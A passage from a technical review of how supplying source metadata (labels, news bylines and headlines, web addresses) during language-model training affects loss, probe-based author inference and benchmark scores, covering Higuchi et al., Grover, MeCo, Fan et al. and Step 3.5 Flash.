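Higuchi and colleagues then tested whether the models' internal activations contained the hidden choices. For each choice, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on activations averaged over five consecutive symbols. They used 7,000 texts for training and another 1,500 for testing. They counted a result as correct at a given level only if the predictions for every choice up to that level were right. Guessing would therefore succeed half the time for the first choice and about 3 percent of the time for all five.

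The models trained with metadata did worse than the model trained without it, even though they had seen which labels go with which texts. Over the first five symbols, the probes for the models trained with three or five choices were about as accurate as guessing, while those for the model trained without metadata were notably more accurate. Most of the difference had disappeared by 50 or 100 symbols.

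The results were similar when the models had to write. Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the start of a text, let it finish the text, and checked whether the grammar could have produced the whole. The table shows the proportion of grammatical texts by prompt length.

| Choices supplied in training | 1 symbol | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
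| 0 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

Given five symbols, the model trained without metadata wrote a grammatical text 81 percent of the time, and the model trained with all five choices never did. The check was lenient, because it accepted any text that the two rule sets at each level could produce in combination. In the small example above, it would accept 11110, which takes its first three symbols from rule set 1 and its last two from rule set 2. A model could therefore infer the wrong source and still pass, but the model trained with all five choices wrote only texts that no combination of the rules allows.

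The evidence that metadata helps with long prompts is weaker. At 25 symbols, the models trained with one or three choices scored about 0.88, compared with 0.816 for the model trained without metadata, each with a reported spread of about 0.03. At 50 symbols, the advantage was only about the size of the spread, and the model trained with all five choices scored slightly below the one trained with none.

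### The same loss at every position

So models with the same average loss can differ greatly in what a probe can recover about the source. But a model might predict worse at the start of a text and better later on, which the average loss would not show. Higuchi and colleagues checked for this by measuring the loss at individual positions, again without metadata.

| Position in the text | Trained without metadata | Trained with 1 choice | Trained with 3 choices | Trained with 5 choices |
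| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9224 | 0.9224 | 0.9224 | 0.9224 |
| 5 | 0.8867 | 0.8867 | 0.8867 | 0.8866 |
| 10 | 0.7244 | 0.7246 | 0.7248 | 0.7248 |
| 25 | 0.7471 | 0.7474 | 0.7472 | 0.7476 |
| 50 | 0.7483 | 0.7484 | 0.7479 | 0.7479 |

The losses never differ by more than 0.0005 at any of these positions. This is hard to reconcile with Higuchi and colleagues' conclusion that models trained with metadata can't infer the source from a short prompt. A model that can't tell which source it is reading should have a higher loss when the next symbol depends on the source. Equal losses at position 5 suggest that the models used the first five symbols equally well, at least for predicting the next one. There is little sign here that the models differed in author inference, if it counts only when it changes the next prediction.

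The probes may have picked up information that the models didn't need yet. In the small example, a predictor that hasn't identified the rule set after 001 predicts the next symbol just as well as one that has. Perhaps the model trained without metadata works out all five choices early, while the others work out only what the next few symbols require. Or the models trained with metadata may store the source in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Neither would affect the loss.

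The differences in writing are more puzzling, because a model writes by predicting one symbol after another. If each model chose symbols at random according to its predicted probabilities, one that produced a grammatical text only 7.2 percent of the time would assign the other 92.8 percent of its probability to impossible texts. Its total loss on true continuations would therefore be at least log₂(1 ÷ 0.072), or 3.8 bits, above the ideal. For a model that produced a grammatical text 81 percent of the time, the minimum excess would be 0.3 bits. Spread over the ninety or so remaining symbols, the difference of 3.5 bits is about 0.04 bits per symbol, roughly fifty times the largest difference in the table of losses. The losses could still match if the less grammatical model predicted more accurately which grammatical texts were likely, but that advantage would have to cancel its errors almost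 exactly at each position.

It's more likely that the models always wrote the symbol with the highest probability. Higuchi and colleagues don't state which method they used, but the results for one-symbol prompts suggest this one. The model trained without metadata scored 0.000 from one symbol and 0.810 from five. If it had sampled from its own well-calibrated probabilities, it would usually have written four plausible symbols after the first, and should then have done nearly as well as with a five-symbol prompt. The score of 0.200 for the model trained with one choice also has a reported spread of 0.400, exactly what one perfect score and four zeros would give.

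If the models always picked the most probable symbol, a tiny difference between two nearly equal probabilities could decide what they wrote, and every later symbol would depend on that choice. Almost identical predictions could then produce a drop from 81 percent to zero. The drop would still matter to anyone who used the models to write, but it wouldn't be a good measure of how much worse they were at inferring the source.

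### Why metadata might weaken inference

Higuchi and colleagues explain their results by splitting prediction into two parts:

p(continuation | text) = sum over sources of p(continuation | text, source) × p(source | text)

The last factor is the inference of the source, and the factor before it is the prediction once the source is known. A model trained without metadata has to learn both from unlabelled text. When half of the training texts have metadata, the model can use them to learn prediction from a known source, but it doesn't need to infer the source in those texts. It learns inference only from the unlabelled half.

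On this account, training with metadata makes a model better at following each source's rules but worse at working out which source applies. The weaker inference does more harm when the prompt is short and contains few clues. A long prompt makes the source obvious, so the model benefits from knowing the rules better. Higuchi and colleagues also use this trade-off to explain why the average loss stayed the same.

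The formula holds for any predictor with consistent probabilities, whether or not it was trained with metadata. It doesn't determine how much the inference worsens or show that a transformer computes the two factors separately. The explanation also implies that models trained with metadata should have a higher loss early in the text and a lower loss later, but the measurements by position show neither. Higuchi and colleagues note the lack of a position effect but don't explain it.

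A model with metadata was trained on half as many unlabelled texts as the model without it, which could explain part of the effect on the probes. Training another model without metadata on half as many texts would test this. If its probes did just as badly on short prompts, the cause would be the shortage of unlabelled text rather than the labels.

### Tests on real text

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, looked for the same dependence on prompt length in models trained on real web pages. Their models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, with or without metadata. The models then answered questions from nine benchmarks, with no metadata in the prompts. When the prompt included five worked examples, the model trained with web addresses averaged 47.8 percent and the model trained without metadata averaged 46.7 percent. With no examples, the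 scores were 46.9 and 46.7 percent.

They regard this as confirmation that metadata in training helps only when the prompt is long enough to reveal the hidden source. The result matches the benefit that Higuchi and colleagues reported for long prompts, but training with web addresses did no harm with short ones. Two of their other models come closer to the full pattern of harm with short prompts and benefit with long ones. The model trained with quality scores averaged 45.8 percent without examples and 46.6 with five, and the one trained with topic and format labels averaged 46.3 and 46.7. Both scored below the standard model with the shorter prompts and about level with it on the longer ones.

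These differences are all around a percentage point or less. Worked examples lengthen the prompt, but they also show the model what kind of answer to give. Even without examples, a benchmark question is usually much longer than five tokens, so the test doesn't cover the lengths at which Higuchi and colleagues found the largest effects.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) later took 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers and trained probes (small neural networks) to identify the writer from a language model's activations at the 100th token. Accuracy was lowest for the language model trained without metadata and highest for those trained with web addresses or detailed topic and format labels. On real text, metadata seems to have made writers easier to identify, the reverse of what happened with the grammars.

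The two results don't necessarily conflict. In the grammars, most of the difference had disappeared by 50 to 100 symbols, and Fan, Hashemi and colleagues didn't test shorter passages. Their metadata also didn't name the writers, whereas Higuchi and colleagues supplied the same choices they later probed for. A web address or topic label may help a model learn distinctions useful for recognising writers, without removing the need to recognise them. The comparison comes from an intermediate layer, and accuracy at identifying the writers reached 100 percent in later layers, so the models may have differed mainly in how early this information became available. Some of the information may also have been about subject matter, if the 13 writers covered different topics.

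### From grammars to human authors

The ceiling on the gap holds for people as well as grammars, and a single artificial example is enough to prove that two models can have equal losses and very different probe results. But the effects may not be the same size in models trained on human writing. Higuchi and colleagues trained their models on 32 sources, each of which appeared many times and as often as the others. Pretraining text comes from millions of people, most of whom contribute very little, so a model has few chances to learn what a particular name predicts.

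In the grammars, full metadata also determines every rule. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi point out that real metadata can't capture the full complexity of natural language. Even someone who knows a columnist's work well can't reduce it to fixed rules, and the columnist may change style from one piece to the next. A model should therefore learn less about a column from its byline than it learns about an artificial text from the five choices.

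The five choices are also independent of one another. In human writing, topic, publication and author are usually correlated, so a model can recognise that a text comes from a cricket magazine and narrow down the author without using the author's style. Experiments with these grammars can't measure how much author inference works this way.

Finally, a grammar makes most texts impossible, so a single symbol can eliminate a source for good. Hardly any phrase is impossible for a human writer, so identifying a person usually takes much more text, and a prompt that is "short" in Higuchi and colleagues' sense could be a paragraph or more of ordinary prose. Impossible texts also affect the non-updating predictor, because it has to average the predictions of every source at every symbol. After 000 in the small example, rule set 2 has no prediction to average, because it can't produce a text that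 starts that way. Without an added rule for such cases, the inference benefit is undefined for these grammars, though not for human authors.

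## News articles with the publisher, date, byline and headline supplied: Grover

News articles have human authors, and publishers usually attach a headline, a date and often a byline. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues used this metadata to make an early direct measurement of the loss gap on real writing. They were studying machine-written disinformation and needed a model that could write whole articles to order, to test ways of detecting its output. The measurement takes up one short passage of their paper. Their largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, so a modern model might have a different gap.

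### Training one model for both conditions

Grover treats an article as five fields in a fixed order: web domain, date, authors, headline and body. Special tokens mark where each field starts and ends. To predict the body, the model receives whichever other fields the experimenter chooses, followed by the token that opens the body.

During training, Zellers and colleagues randomly split each article's fields into two groups, and the model predicted the first group and then the second. For example, if the domain and body were in the first group, the model predicted the body from the domain alone, and then the date, authors and headline from the body. This taught it to produce any field from any combination of the others, so it could also write a new headline for a finished article.

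Grover's developers also deleted fields at random, at the rates given earlier. If each field was equally likely to land in either group, about two fifths of the article bodies in training had nothing in front of them, and a little over a fifth had all four other fields. Training therefore included many examples of both conditions, so an unfamiliar format should explain little of the gap. If the imbalance has any effect, it probably makes the gap slightly too small, because fewer examples had full metadata than had none.

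This design can't show whether training with metadata made Grover worse at inferring the source from the text, as Higuchi and colleagues' explanation of their grammar results would predict. Testing that would require another Grover trained on the same articles without metadata.

### The fall in perplexity

The training articles came from the 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed. Zellers and colleagues took them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using archive files from December 2016 to March 2019. After removing duplicates, they had 120 gigabytes of text. They tested the models on articles from April 2019.

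Supplying all the metadata lowered perplexity on the article body by 0.6 to 0.9 points across three model sizes. The largest model reached 8.7 with metadata, so if its drop was in that range, its perplexity without metadata was between 9.3 and 9.6.

| Perplexity without metadata | Perplexity with metadata | Loss gap in bits per token | Gap as a share of the loss without metadata | Gap over 500 tokens |
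| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.3 | 8.7 | 0.10 | 3.0% | 48 bits |
| 9.6 | 8.7 | 0.14 | 4.4% | 71 bits |

A model that is better at inferring the source should gain less from being given it, so it would be useful to know whether the gap shrank as the models got larger. The range of 0.6 to 0.9 points doesn't settle this, because smaller models have higher perplexities, and the same gain in bits per token lowers a higher perplexity by more points. For example, a fall from 13.9 to 13.0 (invented figures) is also 0.10 bits per token.

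Training on news lowered perplexity much more than supplying metadata did. The two smaller Grover models had perplexities more than 5 points below those of GPT-2 models of the same size. Zellers and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-2's training text also included material other than news. Most of the difference probably comes from how much more Grover had learned about news. Having to infer that a text is a news article should matter little, because an ideal predictor would recognise one within a sentence or two, adding perhaps a few bits to its total loss.

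### More bits than a publisher's name can supply

Because of the entropy ceiling, knowing which of 5,000 publishers ran an article can lower an ideal predictor's total loss on it by at most log₂(5,000), or 12.3 bits. The measured gap is at least 48 bits over 500 tokens, so the publisher's identity alone can't explain it for an ideal predictor. The other fields have ceilings too, but estimating them takes some guesswork. In the table below, only the number of publishers comes from the paper.

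| Field | Assumption | Ceiling in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher | 5,000 equally likely domains | 12.3 |
| Date | Any day in 20 years | 12.8 |
| Byline | A million equally likely names | 19.9 |
| Headline | 12 tokens at 5 bits each | 60 |

The ceilings for the publisher, date and byline add up to 45 bits, less than the lowest estimate of the gap. Even this total is generous, because the assumptions for the date and byline are generous and a byline usually identifies the publisher, so some information is counted twice. On these assumptions, an ideal predictor would need the headline for the rest of the gap, and the headline could supply all of it.

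Grover isn't an ideal predictor, so some of the gap may exist because it failed to use clues in the body when it had no metadata. Two perplexities aren't enough to separate that failure from the effect of the headline.

A headline could save this many bits by making a few words in the article much easier to predict. One *Guardian* headline in the paper is "Timing of May's 'festival of Britain' risks Irish anger", and the article mentions a festival, Theresa May, Northern Ireland and the centenary of Irish partition. If the headline raises the probability of "festival" from one in 10,000 to one in 10 where the word first appears, it saves about 10 bits on that word. Five such words would add up to the low estimate for a whole article, and the saving would be much the same if another reporter had written it.

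In 2019, an anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zellers and colleagues thought it obvious that metadata would reduce perplexity, "in particular headline and domain", and called the result a good sanity check but "not really impressive". The result is convincing evidence that Grover uses its metadata, but it doesn't show which fields matter.

The date can also reveal content, because it narrows down which events an article might cover. It probably revealed less than usual in this experiment, because the test articles were newer than anything in the training data. For example, a model whose training data ended in March 2019 couldn't connect 15 April 2019 with the fire at Notre-Dame that day. The date could still help with events known in advance, such as Easter or a scheduled election.

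### What the publisher and the byline might contribute

A publisher's name can improve predictions for reasons that have little to do with anyone's writing style. When Zellers and colleagues gave Grover the metadata of the *Guardian* article about the festival, the article it generated ended with an invitation to follow Guardian Opinion on Twitter. They also reproduce a real article from Natural News, a site they class as propaganda, which opens with the site's name in brackets and ends with a list of websites as sources. Lines like these are easy to predict once the publisher is known, and they would be just as easy to predict if all the publisher's reporters wrote identically.

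The dataset also includes sites that produce articles from templates, such as American Banking News. An ideal predictor would recognise such a template after about a sentence, so naming the publisher would save only a few bits near the start. The gap on these articles should therefore be small even though the inference benefit is large. These articles also have no individual writer whose style a model could infer.

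The paper's only evidence about bylines is examples of generated text. Grover wrote what Zellers and colleagues call a realistic-looking editorial seemingly by the *New York Times* columnist Paul Krugman, and a review of a *Sharknado* film in the style of Kenneth Turan, a critic at the *Los Angeles Times*. Grover may well have learned something about both writers, but these examples don't separate the effect of the byline from those of the newspaper's name and the headline, which would also push the text towards an opinion column or a film review.

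Another example comes closer to isolating the publisher's effect. Zellers and colleagues gave Grover the headline of a Natural News article against water fluoridation and had it write an article in the style of the *Huffington Post*. The original calls fluoride toxic in its first paragraph. Grover's version opens by calling it the "gold standard" in tooth care, although it later links fluoridation to deaths from cancer. The change of publisher may explain the milder opening, but Grover's word selection is partly random, so another article generated under the original publisher's name might have opened the same way. Measuring the loss on the real article under both names would avoid this randomness.

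### Removing one field at a time

Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020), in *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, removed the fields one at a time, but they measured how accurately models detected machine-written articles, not the models' loss. They used the articles that Zellers and colleagues had assembled for this task, some written by people and some by Grover. They tested Grover itself and BERT-Large, an older Google language model, as detectors.

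| Metadata supplied with the article | Grover's accuracy | BERT-Large's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.6% | 73.0% |
| All four fields | 90.1% | 70.8% |
| All except the headline | 90.0% | 76.8% |
| All except the domain | 90.3% | 75.2% |
| All except the date | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| All except the authors | 90.6% | 69.6% |

The four fields together raised Grover's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, but removing any one of them made almost no difference, and accuracy rose slightly without the authors. Bylines may still be useful, because the fields probably overlap, so that any three help about as much as all four. The same problem arose with the cricket and chess columnists, where the author's name and the topic supplied the same bit of information. Testing each field alone would show whether one is enough.

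The differences between Grover's results with three and four fields are also small enough to be due to chance. If Tan and colleagues used the original test set of 8,000 articles, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

BERT-Large was less accurate with all four metadata fields than with none, and adding the headline to the other three lowered its accuracy by 6 points. An ideal detector would ignore a field that didn't help, so the decline must come from how BERT-Large learned to use the headline.

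A clear effect of bylines on detection wouldn't show how they affect loss. Grover picks each word at random from the most probable candidates and excludes the rest, whereas people sometimes use improbable words. Zellers and colleagues suggest that Grover is the best detector of its own articles because it can locate this cutoff most accurately. Metadata might help a detector reconstruct the probabilities that the generator used, which is a different task from predicting what a human reporter will write next. The headline may be the main source of Grover's loss gap, yet removing it lowered detection accuracy by only 0.1 points.

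### How to isolate the byline

Zellers and colleagues give perplexities for full metadata and for none, but Grover's training also prepared it to work with only some of the fields. They released the models to other researchers, who could measure the loss on the body with the domain, date and headline supplied, then add the byline and measure it again. The difference would be the byline's contribution when the other fields are known. Replacing the byline with the name of another reporter who covers the same subject for the same publisher would show how much of that contribution depends on naming the right reporter.

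Measuring the gap between perplexity with and without metadata at each position would also help show whether Grover infers the source as the article goes on. Zellers and colleagues plotted Grover's perplexity on human-written articles by position, but only with the metadata supplied, so measuring the gap would still require a matching curve without metadata.

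## Web addresses added during pretraining: MeCo and its successors

Zellers and colleagues built Grover to use metadata whenever someone supplied it. Gao and colleagues wanted to use metadata to make training more efficient, but still produce a model that works without it. Their method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), puts each document's source before its text for most of pretraining. The sources are readily available because web crawlers already record the address of every page. The training text is far more varied than Grover's news articles, but the papers on MeCo and its successors mostly report scores on question-answering tasks, which are less direct evidence about the loss gap.

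### How MeCo works

Web pages about Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, range from biographies to jokes about his surname. A model given only the text has to infer the kind of page. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a later study of training with labels, illustrates this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, a few Reddit-like sentences could shift the model's predictions towards Reddit-style text.

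For the first 90 percent of training, Gao and colleagues put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line before each document. They use only the site's domain name, so every English Wikipedia article has the same header. The header is part of the model's input, but only the document's tokens count towards the loss. For the last 10 percent, the "cooldown", the model trains on new documents without headers. Nothing else changes, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) keeps falling on the same schedule.

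Training sequences often contain several documents. Gao and colleagues prevented the model from using one document to predict another, so that unrelated documents couldn't interfere. When they removed this restriction, the standard model's average score fell from 55.7 to 55.0 percent, while MeCo's fell only from 56.7 to 56.6. They suggest that the addresses help a model learn to cope with unrelated documents in the same sequence, a benefit that has nothing to do with who wrote the text.

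### Higher scores without lower perplexity

The main experiment trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Training method | Training tokens | Perplexity | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 160 billion | 13.2 | 55.7% |
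| MeCo | 160 billion | 13.3 | 56.7% |
| Standard | 240 billion | 12.9 | 56.7% |

MeCo matched the task score of a standard model trained on 50 percent more text. But its loss was about 0.01 bits per token higher than that of a standard model trained on the same amount of text as MeCo. Training the standard model on the extra 80 billion tokens lowered its loss by about 0.03 bits per token. Gao and colleagues conclude that perplexity didn't track task performance in their experiments.

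The perplexities of 13.2 and 13.3 come from two separately trained models, apparently both evaluated on plain text, so they show how training with addresses affects prediction without them. They don't give a loss gap, which would require MeCo's perplexity on the same documents with the addresses supplied. Gao and colleagues don't report that figure in the paper or its appendix, but they released their models, so other researchers could measure it.

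The gap might be too small to see in perplexities rounded to one decimal place. English Wikipedia supplies 0.256 percent of DCLM's documents, so by Hutter's bound, an ideal updating predictor loses at most log₂(1 ÷ 0.00256), or 8.6 bits, by not knowing that an article comes from Wikipedia. Over 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.01 bits per token, which would change a perplexity of 13.3 to about 13.2. For a site that supplies one document in 100 million, the limit is about 27 bits, or 0.03 bits per token over the same length. A much larger gap would mean that the model failed to recognise sources from their text, or predicted text without a header poorly.

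The improvement in task scores is also small and uneven. OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, accounts for just over half of it, with a rise from 46.0 to 51.2 percent. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accounts for another third. MeCo did worse than the standard model on three of the ten benchmarks. The standard model scored 50.2 on OpenBookQA after 48 billion tokens before falling to 46.0, so part of the difference may be due to when training stopped.

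To estimate how much chance affects the scores, Gao and colleagues took the standard model at 90 percent of its training and finished the run three times, each time on different data. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. This suggests that chance has little effect in the last stage of training, but the three models shared the first 90 percent, so the check doesn't cover differences that arise earlier.

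The other experiments are better evidence, because MeCo beat standard training in all of them. The improvements were 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and 0.6 at both 3 billion and 8 billion. With two other web collections, C4 and RefinedWeb, they were 1.1 and 0.8 points. OpenBookQA scores improved in all six comparisons, but TruthfulQA scores improved in only three. Training with addresses probably does help a little, though any one of these experiments alone would be weak evidence.

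### Addresses still affect the finished model

The MeCo model can still use address headers after the 10 percent of training that omits them. Gao and colleagues made up an address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, and put it before the questions. MeCo's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 percent, while the standard model's rose from 55.7 to 55.8.

The choice of address made a larger difference when the prompts had no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, MeCo scored 54.7 percent without an address, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address also made the model's writing less toxic, according to an automatic classifier.

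These results show that the finished model makes different predictions for different sources, but they don't measure the size of the loss gap. A multiple-choice score changes only when the model picks a different answer, so a model could lower its loss slightly on thousands of ordinary words without changing any of its answers. Also, a made-up address isn't the real source of the question.

### Why random strings work as well as addresses

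Gao and colleagues varied the header to find out which part helps. Each model in this table has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens. All scores come from prompts without headers.

| Information before each training document | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55.7% |
| Domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org (MeCo) | 56.7% |
| Full web address | 56.8% |
| Ending of the domain name only, such as "org" | 56.2% |
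| Random string for each domain name | 56.7% |
| Topic written by another language model | 56.6% |
| Domain name for the most common 0.2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4% |
| Domain name throughout training, with no cooldown | 50.3% |

The most informative variant replaced each site's name with one random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", on all of that site's documents. In a real address, "physicsforums" reveals the subject and ".co.uk" suggests British spelling. A random string has no such meaning, but a model can still learn what documents with the same string have in common. The strings raised the score as much as real names did, so Gao and colleagues conclude that metadata helps mainly by grouping documents.

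They offer two tentative explanations of why grouping would help. The model may learn which groups contain useful knowledge and prioritise them. Or it may form better-organised representations of the text without learning which groups are useful.

Neither explanation requires a model of individual writers. A domain name groups everything that a site publishes, and DCLM's most common sites include Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, the *Guardian* and a large archive of fan fiction, which all publish many people's work. Documents from the same site could share a subject, a page layout or a house style. On a personal blog, the shared features would include one person's habits, but the average score doesn't separate blogs from other sites.

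Two of the other variants suggest that individual writers contribute little to the improvement. Naming only the most common 0.2 percent of sites, which supply about 42 percent of the documents, gave 0.7 points of the full 1.0-point improvement. Each of those sites has roughly 1,000 documents or more, too many for most individuals to have written. Topic labels such as "technology leader biography" worked nearly as well as domain names, although they group documents by content, often across many sites and writers. But the labels have a different advantage, because a larger model wrote them after reading the start of each document.

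The differences between variants are small for results from single runs. Naming the most common 2 percent of sites scored 56.3 percent, slightly less than naming the most common 0.2 percent, even though it labels more of the documents (about 65 percent). Gao and colleagues infer from both results that MeCo also benefits from labelling rare sites, but the scores don't rise with the number of labels as this would suggest.

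To test whether grouping by writer matters, a researcher could give each writer on a site a different random code and compare these codes with the same codes shuffled among the site's documents. If the correct codes lowered the loss on a writer's new articles more than the shuffled ones did, the model would have learned something about the writers that it didn't get from the site. The improvement could still reflect the writers' usual subjects as well as their style.

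The score fell to 50.3 percent because the model had never trained without a header. Most of the decline came from two benchmarks. CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8 to 37.2 percent and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 42.7 to 28.8, while general-knowledge scores on MMLU fell by only 2.2 points. The model evidently kept much of its knowledge but had trouble showing it in this format. Making one in ten documents an ordinary one throughout training also avoided the problem and gave an average of 56.4.

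### Which kinds of metadata help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi reached a narrower conclusion about which metadata is useful after comparing full web addresses, educational quality scores, and topic and format labels on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value. Instead of using a cooldown, they left the header empty for ten percent of the training documents, spread evenly through training.

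With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels gave no such advantage, and adding either to the addresses removed it. The average was 47.8 percent with addresses alone, 46.7 with addresses and topic labels, and 46.1 with addresses and quality scores.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried MeCo itself and couldn't reproduce its benefit. Their MeCo model averaged 46.7 percent with five examples, the same as standard training, and 46.2 percent with no examples, half a point below standard training. They suggest differences in the data, models and evaluation software could explain this. An improvement that depends on such details is weak evidence about something as general as how models represent writers.

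The results for topics also appear to contradict those of Gao and colleagues, whose topic labels worked almost as well as domain names, but the two studies used different kinds of labels. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used 24 topics and 24 formats, which combine into 576 categories, while Gao and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each document.

In a follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tested whether this difference in detail was responsible. They added topic and format descriptions written by a language model, and quality scores on a scale about ten times finer. Both now helped. These are the average scores with the metadata placed before each training document:

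| Metadata | Coarse version | Detailed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality score | 46.6% | 47.3% |
| Topic and format | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Web address | | 47.7% |
| None (standard training) | 46.7% | |

They conclude that metadata has to be detailed to speed up training. This reconciles the results for topics and fits Gao and colleagues' finding that "org" alone helps less than a full domain name. More detail improved each kind of label, but the amount of information in a label doesn't predict its benefit across kinds. The detailed quality scores run from 25 to 50, so they distinguish at most 26 groups and carry at most 4.7 bits. The coarse topic and format labels distinguish 576 groups and can carry up to 9.2 bits, yet of the two, only the quality scores helped.

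Another of their experiments is harder to explain by grouping. Putting the same five new tokens, which carried no information, before documents raised the average score to 47.1 percent, 0.4 points above standard training. The model's attention to these tokens (how heavily it weights them when processing later ones) differed between high- and low-quality documents, so it may have used them to store its own estimate of quality. Part of the improvement from any header might therefore not depend on its content. Gao and colleagues' experiment with random codes needs a control for this, such as assigning the codes to documents at random so that they no longer identify a source.

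The follow-up guards against chance better than the earlier studies, because Fan, Hashemi and colleagues averaged three training runs for every configuration that beat standard training. But they seem to have trained the standard model only once, since its scores are identical to the earlier paper's on all nine benchmarks. If that run scored low by chance, all the improvements would look too large.

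### Why the loss falls faster with web addresses

Both papers by Fan and colleagues also plot training loss. In the first, perplexity is lower with web addresses from the beginning of training, and quality scores and topic labels make no noticeable difference. Neither paper gives the values behind the curves, so the size of the difference in bits isn't available.

These curves were measured on training documents, and the model trained with addresses had the address for 90 percent of them. But Gao and colleagues found no improvement in perplexity, which they appear to have measured without addresses. This contrast matches what Higuchi and colleagues found with their artificial grammars. The faster fall in the curves could therefore come almost entirely from having the address available, which would make it close to a real loss gap.

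But a full web address contains more than the publisher's identity. The last part of "https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata", for example, shows the article's subject. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained models on different parts of the address to see which parts mattered.

| Part of the address | Example | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata | 47.7% |
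| Opening | https:// | 46.6% |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 47.2% |
| Path | /wiki/Metadata | 46.9% |

The domain name did more for the task scores than the path did. The loss behaved differently. With only the path, it fell nearly as fast as with the whole address, which Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put down to copying. A path is often a short summary of the page, so the model can predict some of the page's words by repeating them. (One sentence in the main text credits the opening, "https://", with the faster fall, but the appendix names the path, and only the path contains words to copy.)

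The path lowers the loss more than any other part of the address, but it carries the least information about who produced the text. A path such as "/wiki/Bill_Gates" works like the headline in Grover's metadata. The domain name comes closest to author information, but the caption to the loss curves mentions a faster fall only for the path and the full address. Given the entropy ceiling, we would expect this from a model that recognises most sites quickly. But the curves would look the same if the model had learned little about individual sites and so gained nothing from their names.

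MeCo uses only the domain name, so copying from the path can't explain its higher task scores. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found no clear relation between training loss and task scores. Detailed quality scores and topic descriptions improved task scores without visibly making the loss fall faster.

They also measured which tokens the model attended to in 100 documents with full addresses. A large share of the attention to the address went to "https://", which is almost the same for every document and didn't improve the scores when used alone. Models often direct surplus attention to the first few tokens, whatever those contain. Adding up a model's attention to an author label could therefore overestimate how much computation it uses on author information.

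### Predicting the source from the text

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also moved the metadata to the end of the document, where the model can't use it to predict the text. They included the metadata tokens in the training loss so that the model would learn to predict them from the text. When the metadata is a web address, this amounts to training the model directly to recognise where a text comes from.

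That training barely affected scores on general tasks. The model with addresses at the end averaged 46.8 percent, compared with 46.7 for standard training. Detailed topic and format descriptions worked best in this position, averaging 47.3, and the model trained with them reached the standard model's final score after 80 billion tokens. However, placing addresses at the end did make the model represent writers more clearly, since probes could more easily identify who wrote *Guardian* articles from its activations.

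This arrangement could provide a separate estimate of how much a text reveals about its source. For an ideal predictor, the loss gap summed over a text equals the uncertainty about the source before reading the text minus the uncertainty afterwards. How common each source is gives the first uncertainty, and a model that predicts the source at the end of a document gives an estimate of the second. For example, if a domain name has a loss of 12 bits before any text and 3 bits after an article (invented figures), the article gives 9 bits of information about its source, and naming the source at the start would reduce an ideal predictor's total loss on the article by 9 bits.

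A trained model won't use every clue, so it is likely to overstate the remaining uncertainty, and the estimate would tend to be too low. Comparing the estimate with a directly measured loss gap would still help show how much of the gap comes from failed inference. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues left the metadata tokens out of their reported losses, so the estimate can't be calculated from their published results.

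A researcher could use the same model to measure how quickly a source becomes recognisable, by having it predict the address after 50 tokens, 100 tokens and so on. The model would first need some training on short passages, because it learned to predict addresses only at the end of a sequence.

### Metadata in Step 3.5 Flash

Developers have also trained much larger models with metadata. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a model with 196 billion parameters that uses 11 billion of them for each token. StepFun trained it on 17.2 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many as in Gao and colleagues' main experiment. Each training example starts with a readable line of metadata that gives the content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source.

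For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun counted the metadata towards the loss, so the model learned to predict the metadata as well as the text. After that, StepFun kept the metadata in the training data but excluded it from the loss. StepFun reasoned that the model had probably learned to use the metadata by then, so the rest of training could focus on the text. Gao and colleagues left the header out of the loss from the start.

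StepFun justifies the metadata partly by saying that knowing a document's language or type reduces uncertainty about what comes next. But an ideal predictor would recognise English or computer code almost at once, so these two fields should help it very little over a long document. The source could help more, depending on how specific it is. StepFun considered the method worth using at the scale of Step 3.5 Flash, but gives no comparison with a model trained without the metadata, so we can't tell how much the method achieved.

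The early phase could still be useful for measuring the inference benefit. A model that has learned to predict the metadata line before seeing any text can estimate how common each kind of source is. The label-averaging procedure needs that estimate, along with predictions of the text under each label, which the model can also make. However, the result would reveal little about author inference unless the labels identified writers.

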